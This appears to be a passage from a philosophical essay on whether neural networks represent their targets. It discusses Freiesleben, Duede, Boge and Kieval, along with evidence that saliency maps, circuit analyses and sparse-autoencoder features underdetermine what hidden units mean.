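*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a model can represent its target. In an *elementwise representational* model, every variable, relation and parameter represents something in the target. This is stricter than rich representation, which requires only that most components have a meaning. In a model with *holistic representationality*, only the model as a whole represents aspects of the target.

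Their example is a researcher called Laura, who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. She uses data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and fits a straight line that predicts a student's mathematics grade from their Portuguese grade $x$:

$$\hat{y} = 10.46 + 0.77\,(x - 12.55)$$

The predicted mathematics grade for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 is 10.46. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91), so the model predicts about 12.3 for a student with 15 in Portuguese. Laura can read her conclusion directly from the 0.77 if the regression's assumptions hold.

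She then trains a three-layer network on all the information about the students, such as their age and their parents' education. On data she had set aside, the average squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from 4 points to about 3. (Some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than the network.) But no weight in the network corresponds to 0.77. A large weight could raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

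Freiesleben and colleagues think trying to find a meaning for each component is hopeless. As evidence, they point to the neuron that responds to cats, cars and bees. They also cite experiments in which changing a unit associated with a concept didn't affect the prediction as expected. The more recent studies of single neurons make this pessimism less convincing, but the alternative Freiesleben and colleagues propose would work even if the pessimism were wrong.

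The alternative starts from the loss. Although the loss contains nothing about what a hidden unit should mean, it does determine what the output of an ideal network means. Suppose that three students have identical records but mathematics grades of 8, 10 and 15. The network has to make the same prediction $c$ for all three, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-c)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \left(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c\right)^2$$

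where $Y$ is the grade. Nothing the network does can change the variance, so the best prediction is the mean, 11. If Laura had trained the network to minimise the absolute error instead, the best prediction would have been the median, 10. An ideal network trained on squared error therefore represents the average grade of students with a given record, written $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. A real network approximates it.

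Laura can use this to answer her original question in five steps:

1. She states the question as a statistical quantity, the expected mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$.
2. She checks that an ideal network could answer it. The network also uses other information about each student, so she needs to know how that information varies among students with the same Portuguese grade.
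3. She defines a calculation that extracts the answer from the network $\hat{m}$, which is to average its predictions over those students:

$$g(x_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{m}(X) \mid X_p = x_p\right]$$

4. She estimates this average from the data she has. To get more cases, she adds copies of the students with their Portuguese grades shifted by one, two or three points in either direction, because students have good and bad days and teachers don't grade consistently.
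5. She calculates how uncertain the result is, both because her data are limited and because her network isn't ideal.

The resulting curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. A straight line couldn't have shown this, since its slope is constant. But few students scored outside that range, and the uncertainty there is so large that the curve may be wrong. Most of the uncertainty seems to come from the network. To calculate that part, Laura must assume that training would produce the ideal network on average, which she can't test.

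Freiesleben and colleagues address the possible objection that Laura could have averaged the students' actual grades without a network. They answer that a network is useful when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future. The network then estimates the outcome for cases that fall between known ones.

They also warn against confusing this kind of inference with an audit of the model. An auditor may want to know what the network predicts for an otherwise excellent student with a 2 in Portuguese, even if no such student exists. A scientist who wants to learn about students should avoid such cases, because the network's prediction may not reflect anything in the world. Many interpretability methods create such unrealistic cases by shuffling each input separately.

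Laura can learn only about associations. She can't normally use the network to find out whether extra lessons in Portuguese would improve students' mathematics, because that is a causal question. The method is also harder to apply to images. A biologist asks questions about cells, but the network's inputs are pixels, so somebody first has to translate one into the other.

None of the five steps requires Laura to know what a hidden unit does or to state the network's overall rule. Neither structural nor algorithmic opacity prevents her from completing them, as long as she knows what the inputs measure, which loss the network minimised and how accurate it is.

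She can't use the method to find out whether the network is richly representational, though. Networks A, B and C, which compare two rooms, give the same answers for all temperatures from zero upwards. Anyone who studied only their inputs and outputs in that range would describe them identically, even though some of their hidden units are much easier to interpret than others. Freiesleben and colleagues do argue that networks are not elementwise representational, which is a negative answer about richness. But their positive proposal is about what the output represents, and it would be the same even if networks were elementwise representational.

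Freiesleben and colleagues don't think networks are unique in this respect, because physicists disagree about how to interpret the wave function and some ordinary statistical models have parameters that are hard to interpret. They therefore see a continuum between models that represent element by element and models that represent only as a whole.

### Duede's revision of 2025

In the 2023 abstract of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede concluded that deep learning models "are best understood as highly idealized models". Duede revised the paper in March 2025 and dropped the mention of idealization from the abstract. Duede still maintains that the models represent their targets in the relational sense, but adds that we generally have no good reason to believe these representations divide into parts with meanings of their own. The revised abstract describes the models'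 representational capacity as "largely global, rather than decomposable into stable, local subrepresentations".

The two versions differ because a highly idealized model omits or distorts much of its target, while a global one spreads its content over the whole model. Schelling's board is idealized but not global, because each coin stands for one person. A network could be global and leave out very little.

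Suppose a hidden layer has two units. One holds the temperature plus the dew point, and the other holds the temperature minus the dew point. If the temperature is 14 degrees and the dew point is 10, the units hold 24 and 4. Neither unit stands for the temperature or the dew point alone, but halving the sum of the two values gives the temperature and halving their difference gives the dew point, so the layer has lost no information about either.

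Whether this layer is decomposable depends on what counts as a part. If only single units count, no part represents the temperature. If combinations of units also count, the layer divides neatly into two parts. A layer is therefore global in a demanding sense only if no combination of its units represents a quantity such as the temperature, or none keeps the same meaning from one day to the next. Duede's word "stable" suggests that this constancy matters.

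The revised abstract also moves from a claim about evidence to a claim about networks. Lacking a good reason to believe that a network's representations are decomposable doesn't give us a good reason to believe that they aren't. Opacity supports only the weaker claim, because people who can't read the components can't rule out that they have meanings. The studies that found mostly readable neurons in language models came out in 2026, after the revision. If they are right, there is some reason to expect stable local parts, at least in such models.

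In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that networks often rely on disconnected components that work locally, rather than on a single broadly applicable structure. Training tends to find patchwork solutions first, and there is little pressure to unify them once the predictions are good enough. For example, a weather network might have one mechanism for winter fog and another for summer storms.

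Freeborn's claim would make no difference to Laura's method, because a patchwork of separate mechanisms can still approximate the right averages. But it affects how we understand Duede's word "global". Such a network wouldn't contain one unified picture of the atmosphere, even if none of its neurons were readable.

If Duede's revised claim is true, complete transparency wouldn't help anyone find meanings in individual components, because most components would have none. But to show that the claim is true, people would need to know more about a network's interior, because they would have to rule out every way of dividing it into meaningful parts. Unlike the whole-model view of Freiesleben and colleagues, the revised claim answers the question of richness, because if a network's content is largely global, most of its components can't each have a meaning.

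### Boge on parts without content

Florian Boge argues that the internal structure of a network lacks the content that would let scientists reason from its parts to the world. Boge compares networks with the equation for a damped oscillation. In one use, the equation's variable stands for the position of a weight on a spring and one of the constants for friction. In another, the variable stands for the concentration of a chemical, and the constants change their meanings to match. If engineers reuse a network's design for a new task, the inputs and outputs also get new meanings, but the weights have no meaning in either task.

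Boge also distinguishes unrealistic models from models that lack content. Schelling's board relies on false assumptions about how people move, but those assumptions are still about people and moving. Boge thinks most of a network's parts aren't about anything. If this is right, Sullivan's comparison with toy models overlooks an important difference, because most of a network's parts have no content for a key to translate.

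Some respectable science has also used formulas of this kind. The Rydberg formula gives the wavelengths $\lambda$ of the light that hydrogen emits:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2} - \frac{1}{n_2^2}\right)$$

The Rydberg formula gives the wavelength of hydrogen's red line, about 656 nanometres, when $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 3$. Physicists could use the formula before anyone knew what the whole numbers stood for. Niels Bohr's model of the atom later connected them to the orbits of the electron. So part of a model can be useful for years before a theory gives it a meaning.

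Boge accepts that people can associate some units in an image network with features such as edges. But in Boge's view a model is a tool that conscious agents use, and a network isn't such an agent. The network therefore doesn't contain a finished model of the world for people to uncover. If people want such a model, they have to construct it themselves, perhaps using the network.

### Kieval on the missing practice of interpretation

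Kieval argues that generic networks lack shared conventions for interpretation as well as content. By generic, he means networks with a general-purpose design that scientists apply to a problem without building in much theory about it. Scientists who use traditional models share conventions, often so familiar that nobody states them, for dividing a model into parts and reading each part as a feature of the target. Kieval finds no such conventions for the inside of a network. People train it, run it and use the answer, and in his view the network itself, not the scientist, uses its learned representations.

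He agrees with Sullivan that engineers make idealizing assumptions when they choose data and designs. But he thinks her account still depends on people mapping parts of a model to features of its target, which users of networks don't normally do. They need only an inference of the form "the model outputs P, therefore C", where C is a claim about the target. If the weather network outputs 14, the forecaster concludes that tomorrow's temperature will be 14 degrees.

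To find out whether this is enough, Kieval turns to an account that defines representation through inference. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) developed it in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto* to avoid starting from denotation or any other representational relation. As Kieval explains it, a model scientifically represents its target if and only if people can draw scientifically justified conclusions from the model that answer questions about the target. A scientific community justifies these conclusions by securing five interdependent entitlements.

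| Entitlement | What the community must be able to do | Example from the weather network |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | infer a claim about the target from the model | conclude from an output of 14 that tomorrow will reach 14 degrees |
| Characterization | interpret the model's elements using background knowledge of the target | say what the hidden units stand for |
| Relevance | show that the model, so interpreted, can answer the question despite its idealizations | explain why three readings are enough for this forecast |
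| Measurement | justify how it measures quantities and sets the model's values | defend the choice and accuracy of the barometer |
| No defeaters | rule out facts that would refute the conclusion or undercut its support | check that the thermometer wasn't broken |

Kieval allows that generic networks can have Derivation in the special case where the model's output is itself the conclusion. He thinks that choices about data and design secure Relevance, and that choices about sampling and input variables secure Measurement. But he thinks generic networks lack Characterization. If all five entitlements are necessary, a generic network can't justify conclusions about its target in the way that scientific representation requires.

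Ratti describes how, in psychiatry, an expert may help engineers decide which features to extract from brain images, such as the thickness of the cortex. Everyone then knows what these features mean before the model uses them. A network that works directly on the images instead constructs its own features by passing filters over the pixels, and nobody has to decide what those features stand for.

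But Characterization can't be entirely absent if Kieval is right about the other entitlements. On the account he uses, justifying a measurement requires some interpretation of the variables, and Relevance can't be assessed without a characterization. The weather network's inputs and output are interpreted as readings at the station. Kieval's claim is therefore more convincing if it applies only to the hidden layers. It then leaves open how many of a model's elements people must interpret before the model represents anything, which is close to the question of richness.

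Kieval argues that inference-based accounts of representation face a dilemma. Their defenders could insist that people must reason from interpreted parts of a model, but then many successful scientific tools wouldn't count as representations. Or they could accept any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another. Neural networks would then count, but so might an old sailor's knee that reliably aches before rain. Calling a model a representation would then explain very little about how scientists learn from it.

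The more permissive option has some support in Mauricio Suárez's *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), which sets only two necessary conditions. Representation must have a direction, from the model to the target, and the model must allow people to reason about the target. Kieval thinks a minimal version of this view could accommodate networks, although Suárez doesn't discuss cases in which people don't reason from a model's parts. Kieval suspects many philosophers would regard this as a change in the meaning of the term. They developed their vocabulary for an older style of modelling, and networks don't fit it well.

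Distinguishing a network from its predictions can soften the dilemma. Kieval grants that the predictions have definite content about the target and that scientists reason with them. A prediction of 14 degrees, for example, can represent tomorrow's temperature even if the network that produced it represents nothing.

Sartori (2026) raises another objection in *Smugglers of reference*, arguing that even the inferential account of Khalifa, Millson and Risjord ends up relying on denotation. If so, the sailor's knee wouldn't represent the weather just because people draw conclusions from it. Somebody would also have to use the ache to denote something about the weather. On Duede's view, a network's inputs and outputs already meet this requirement, but its hidden units don't.

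In a draft abstract of *Representation Learning without Representationalism*, a chapter he published in 2025, Kieval called it a mistake to explain the scientific value of deep learning models by their capacity to represent the world, and proposed treating them as artifacts instead. In the 2026 paper, however, he allows that some networks count as representations if scientists build theoretical knowledge into their design.

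Probes and interventions can show that a network uses information about the dew point, but Kieval regards this mainly as an explanation of the network. He doesn't think it supplies what generic networks lack, because it needn't give forecasters a representation they can use to reason about the atmosphere.

Still, forecasters could develop the missing practice. They might agree on labels for the hidden units, test those labels, and start drawing conclusions about the atmosphere from what the units do, much as Bohr did for the whole numbers in Rydberg's formula. Opacity would be a serious obstacle, because forecasters can't sensibly label a unit without knowing what it computes.

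The practice would change how richly the network represents the atmosphere without changing its weights. One weather service's model could then be richly representational while another service's identical copy, used without the labels, was not. Anyone who thinks richness is a match between a network's parts and the world will find this hard to accept, since the two copies match the world equally well.

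## Whether tests of components single out one reading

Forecasters who label a network's hidden units need to tell a correct label from one that only sounds right. Suppose one team reads a unit as the dew point and another reads it as the chance of cloud. If both readings pass every test they can think of, the teams still don't know what the unit stands for, and structural opacity remains. Interpretability researchers have run into this problem repeatedly, first with pictures that highlight parts of an image.

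### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses slopes. If $S(x)$ is the score an image classifier gives to "eagle" for the image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The map gives, for each number in the image, the slope of the score, which is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed slightly. An image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each contains 268,203 numbers, so its map has as many slopes, and researchers display the large ones as bright spots. If the score were $3x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the slopes would be 3 and −0.5 for every input, but in a deep network they differ from image to image.

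Researchers can apply the same method to hidden layers. Suppose the bright spots fall on the eagle's beak, eyes and white head. The network may have concepts of these parts and combine them into the concept of an eagle, but the same map is compatible with many other accounts of what the network is doing, which is why Duede calls such procedures "mercilessly underdetermined". For example, inactive units may matter as much as active ones. A ReLU unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the slopes, even if the network would have given a different answer had the unit been active. Networks that work differently inside can also have identical maps, as the two-room networks A and B do for temperatures above zero.

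Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests and found that some popular maps barely depended on the network. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backwards, and checked whether the maps changed. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new copy of the network. The copy memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but could only guess on new images. A map that looks the same for this copy as for the original can't explain how the original tells eagles from other birds.

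Plain slopes and GradCAM, which takes the slopes at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided BackProp, which discards negative slopes on the way back through the ReLU units, failed. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Some other methods were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed completely, which someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed.

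Around the same time, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found that maps can change drastically when the image hardly changes. For a map $I(x)$, they searched for a small change $\delta$ to the image that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

while the network's label stays the same. $D$ measures how different the two maps are, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel value may move, for instance by 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In tests on 512 images, they could move the bright region away from the object without any visible change to the picture. This worked for plain slopes and for two more elaborate methods.

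They attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which bends so often that a tiny change to the image can make the slopes very different. Each map of plain slopes is still accurate for its own image. But a slope that changes when nothing visible has changed is poor evidence that the network has a lasting concept of a beak.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images and the task. In new tests, each image contained two objects, and only one of them determined the correct label. Plain slopes and Guided BackProp both passed, so these tests gave no reason to prefer either. More fundamentally, nobody generally knows what the correct map would be.

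### Two readings of one small network

Later methods look directly at hidden units and use stricter tests, but rival readings can pass these as well. A network small enough to check by hand shows how. It receives two switches, $a$ and $b$, each 0 for off or 1 for on, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is on. Logicians call this function XOR. The network has two hidden layers with two units each:

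$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-a-b)$$

$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{u_1-u_2}{2}\right), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\tfrac{u_2-u_1}{2}\right), \qquad y = 1 - v_1 - v_2$$

| Switches on | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst reads each unit's value as the answer to a yes-or-no question and must decide how high a value counts as "yes". If she puts the cutoff for the first layer at 0.5, $u_1$ means "at least one switch is on" and $u_2$ means "not both are on". The network then returns 1 when both answers are yes. If she puts the cutoff at 1.5, $u_1$ means "both are on" and $u_2$ means "neither is on", and the network returns 1 when both answers are no. Either way, the first-layer answers are enough to work out the second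 layer and the output for every input, even though the two readings of $u_1$ are incompatible.

To test the two readings further, the analyst can turn both switches on, so that $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 0$, and then replace $u_1$ with 1, the value it has when only one switch is on. On the first reading, $u_1$ still means yes and $u_2$ still means no, so the output should be 0. On the second, both units now mean no, so the output should be 1. The network returns 0.5.

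So both readings are wrong. Unit $u_1$ counts the switches that are on, $u_2$ counts those that are off, and the output falls as the two counts move apart. An analyst who considered only yes-or-no questions could not have found this explanation.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for rival readings. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, and tested explanations in two ways.

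The first method was to search for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers after everything else has been removed. The search found 85 perfect ones. The next step was to try to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose answers fit the unit's values. This produced 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The second way started with an algorithm. The researchers wrote down two formulas for XOR and searched for units that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of a formula would. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each formula.

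The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median went from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one reading by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

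These counts somewhat exaggerate the conflict. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both are true if the network contains two working copies of that algorithm. The restriction to logic gates may also create rival readings, as it did for the network with counting units. However, redundancy doesn't easily explain why two different formulas matched the same network perfectly.

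Networks that learn only one simple task may also have unusually many units that the task doesn't require. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but adding more than four gates didn't reduce it significantly further. Large models perform many tasks, which should reduce the number of explanations, but they also have far more units, which should increase it. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

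### When the map does the work

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which specifies where in the hidden layers each of the algorithm's variables is located. A simple map assigns each variable to its own group of units. A linear map can also assign variables to weighted sums of units. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

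They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as sentences are, and that the network have enough structure to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order. It also requires that every layer be able to lead to every possible output and that different inputs always produce different hidden states.

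The last condition matters because, if every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in a hidden layer, a complicated enough map can identify the input from that pattern and look up whatever value the algorithm would have had at that point. The map then works like a table of answers, and we would learn little from it about how the network reaches its own answers.

Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice too. They tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then chooses one. With a non-linear map, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task.

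When the test sentences contained names that the researchers hadn't used to fit the map, the match no longer held. The map had apparently learned only how to handle the particular names it was fitted on.

### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into a longer list of features, are supposed to find units of meaning without anyone specifying them in advance. But the list depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the features in each pair as similar as possible.

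A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both the half of the autoencoder that detects features and the half that rebuilds the activity, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (A similarity of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.) For the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of about 131,000 features, 30% were. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, about 35% of features appeared in just one.

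Some features that appeared in only one run had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in another run responded to letters inside longer words. A meteorologist who trained a single autoencoder on a forecasting network could therefore get a list of plausible labels that differed substantially from the list a colleague got by starting from different random numbers.

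Good labels may not show that the network has learned anything either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the 2018 randomisation test with autoencoders. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the randomised models, and had a language model write and score labels for the features. In the larger models, the labels scored about as well as those for trained networks.

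The labels for the random networks may still have been accurate, because a random network passes on information about which word it is processing, and a feature may really respond to that word. A simple measure, the range of words a feature responds to, did distinguish the two kinds of network. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random networks they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

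In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding specific concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits the model's behaviour through the features.

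The researchers also built artificial data out of 3,200 known features so they could check the autoencoders' output directly. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of four popular designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

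### How far the replies narrow the choice

Defenders of interpretability can respond by restricting the permitted maps. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. So the restriction excludes most of the look-up tables. But it is justified only if networks store their variables as weighted sums, since a linear test will miss any variables stored in another way. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't state precisely their intuition in favour of linear maps.

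A better argument for reading single neurons is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons before that step usually changes what the network computes. This gives neurons a special status that arbitrary combinations lack. Labels for single neurons, such as Cammarata's, also don't depend on the random seed of an autoencoder. However, knowing that a neuron is the right unit to interpret doesn't tell us what it means. The analyst studying the two switches had the right unit in $u_1$ and still had two wrong readings of it.

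Another response is to accept a reading only if interventions based on it succeed. This narrows the choice, since a single intervention excluded both of the analyst's readings. But all 159 matches that Méloux and colleagues found passed their intervention test, and so did the maps to random language models.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard based on the theory of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for all of a network's states and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Suppose one half of a network computes XOR as "at least one but not both" and the other half as "one without the other". Either half might give the right answers alone, but a description of one wouldn't account for what the other contributes. This standard would exclude many partial circuits, though it is unclear how many of the 45,543 readings would meet it. Méloux and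 colleagues doubt that simplicity could decide among the remaining readings. It didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to dismiss an entirely different account because it needs one more unit.

A third option is to trust only features that recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The average chance of a feature reappearing was about 75%. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were removed in greater numbers because they are active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and word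 fragments.

The unstable features from different runs still covered much the same region of the layer's activity, even when few individual directions matched, so they weren't just noise. The autoencoders seem to have divided one region along different axes, much as you can record a temperature and a dew point either separately or as their sum and difference. Some of the differences between runs are therefore different descriptions of the same information.

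Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a theoretical reason to expect recurrence. They assume that a model builds every hidden state from a few features on a fixed list, that the features' directions are distinct enough for the features to be recovered from the state, and that the inputs combine features in sufficiently varied ways. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other list can describe every state exactly with fewer features at a time. A shorter list can describe every state exactly only if some states need at least twice as many features.

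They illustrate this with someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word that removes the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

The theorem doesn't prove that real networks have such a list, but Peng and colleagues also derive predictions from the theory. One is that the most common features should survive as autoencoders get larger. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a counterpart at all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis, an older statistical method, never matched more than 15% of the time.

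The 70% is compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama. Small autoencoders have room mainly for common features, while very large ones also contain many rare features, which seem to depend more on chance. Paulo and Belrose also compared different models and required a match in both halves of the autoencoder. The results of Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data fit the same pattern, since the autoencoders recovered the common features and missed most of the rest.

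More data helps as well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although even the smallest sample was enough to reconstruct the model's activity fairly well. They also proved that runs converge on the same features as the data increases, but the proof assumes that there is just one best set of features to find, an assumption the critics doubt.

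A feature's recurrence also isn't enough without evidence that the network uses it. Guided BackProp produces very stable maps because it mostly ignores what the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are more persuasive because the stable features they found also mattered to the model's predictions.

Finally, one can accept any reading that is good enough for a given purpose. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity rather than a complete list of what the network really uses. Méloux and colleagues note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics assume different basic entities but make identical predictions. Likewise, an engineer who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to choose between explanations of it.

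This response removes the need to choose a reading without narrowing the options. It works well for engineering, but it leaves Duede's question unanswered unless the surviving readings are just different ways of saying the same thing. This is less of a problem for people who think a component gets its meaning from its users' interpretation, because they can adopt any useful reading that supports true conclusions about the target.

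### What would settle the meaning of one component

Suppose a group of meteorologists thinks that a certain hidden unit in the weather network holds the dew point. To show that structural opacity no longer affects this unit, they would need to do at least four things:

1. Choose a simple rule for converting the unit's value into a dew point, and check it on days and at weather stations that played no part in choosing the rule. A look-up table would fail here.
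2. Repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the network with random weights. If it works equally well there, the evidence doesn't depend on anything the network learned.
3. Change the unit's value and check that the forecast changes by the amount their reading predicts. The most informative cases are those where rival readings, such as "chance of cloud", predict something different.
4. Replace the unit's value with a dew point calculated from the weather data, and check that the forecasts remain as good. If they get worse, the unit carries something else as well.

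The meteorologists can allow more than one reading to survive, as long as they can be translated into one another. For example, one colleague could give the unit's value in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and both would be right.

Researchers can test their reading of a unit only against rival readings that somebody has thought of, so a defender of Duede's argument could say that the unit's meaning is still underdetermined. But the claim that a barometer measures air pressure can also be tested only against rivals that somebody has thought of. If this limit is enough to block direct assessment, the problem isn't specific to neural networks.

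The network that adds numbers modulo 113 comes close to meeting the standard, since simple formulas could replace most of its hidden neurons with almost no loss in performance. The evidence is weaker for large language models, because the written descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested could only partly replace neurons.

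## Whether what is found inside concerns the world or only the data

An interpretation of a hidden unit can pass every test and still describe the data rather than the thing scientists want to study. Suppose the weather station's humidity sensor has a fault that makes it stick at 100% for a day after a fog. A network trained on the station's records could then develop a hidden unit that activates only when the humidity reading is exactly 100 and shifts the forecast towards the weather that usually follows fog. The meteorologists can say exactly what this unit computes. Their interpretation holds on new days, fails for a copy of the network with random weights, and correctly predicts what happens when they change the unit's value. But they still don't know whether the unit represents moist air or a stuck sensor.

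Most dependable patterns in data have some cause in the world, which may be the atmosphere, a faulty instrument or the habits of the people who kept the records. Tracking a pattern counts towards rich representation only if its cause belongs to the target. If the target is the weather, a unit that tracks a stuck sensor has no meaning in terms of the weather, even if the unit improves the forecasts.

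### From explaining the network to explaining the target

So far the meteorologists' reading is model-directed in Duede's sense, because it explains the network rather than the weather. But networks construct their own transformations from data, so some scientists hope that reading those transformations will reveal undiscovered mechanisms in nature. Duede thinks this hope leads people to move to world-directed claims about the target without noticing.

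In the weather example, the meteorologists would make this mistake if they inferred "saturated air makes the next day cooler" from "this unit lowers the forecast when the humidity reading is 100". They would have to assume that a reading of 100 means saturated air and that saturated air has this effect, and neither assumption follows from what they know about the unit.

Duede therefore demands reasons that don't already assume the network richly represents its target. Without them, the reasoning can be circular. A scientist who assumes that hidden units represent the atmosphere will treat any reliable pattern in a unit as a discovery about the atmosphere, and may then count that discovery as evidence for the assumption.

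Kieval points to the same gap when he complains that probes and interventions mainly explain the network. He considers these methods "in an important sense directed at the wrong target".

The complaint is partly right, but scientists can still learn about the target from facts about a network. Suppose the meteorologists cut off the humidity input, and the network keeps forecasting just as accurately for several years. They have learned that temperature and pressure alone contain enough information to forecast that well at this station. This conclusion about the station's weather follows from the accuracy of the forecasts together with a fact about which inputs the network uses. Duede similarly grants that measuring a network's sensitivity to its inputs can give scientists preliminary evidence about which aspects of the target matter for the outcome.

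But these claims are about association, and they hold only where the data resemble the records. They also depend on the inputs, whose meaning people already know. Inferring something about the target from a hidden unit is harder, and early experiments on image classifiers showed how this can go wrong.

### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for small sets of pixels that were enough to preserve a network's answer. They started with a whole image, repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, and kept the last 5% of the pixels. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships and birds. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so about 51 remained.

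One network classified 92.5% of both the full images and the selected fragments correctly. It did no better than guessing when the researchers kept a random 5% of the pixels. Four people who looked at 100 of the selected fragments classified an average of 19.2% correctly, while people who see the full images get about 94% right.

Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for cases where a network finds strong evidence for an answer in parts of an image that have no meaningful content. It is related to *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a pattern that works for the available data but may fail elsewhere. For example, a network for detecting skin cancer relied on rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists had put rulers next to moles they already suspected.

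Larger photographs from the ImageNet collection gave similar results. On average, a widely used network needed only about 9% of an image's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. For a pizza, these pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table. For a giant panda, they included bamboo, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

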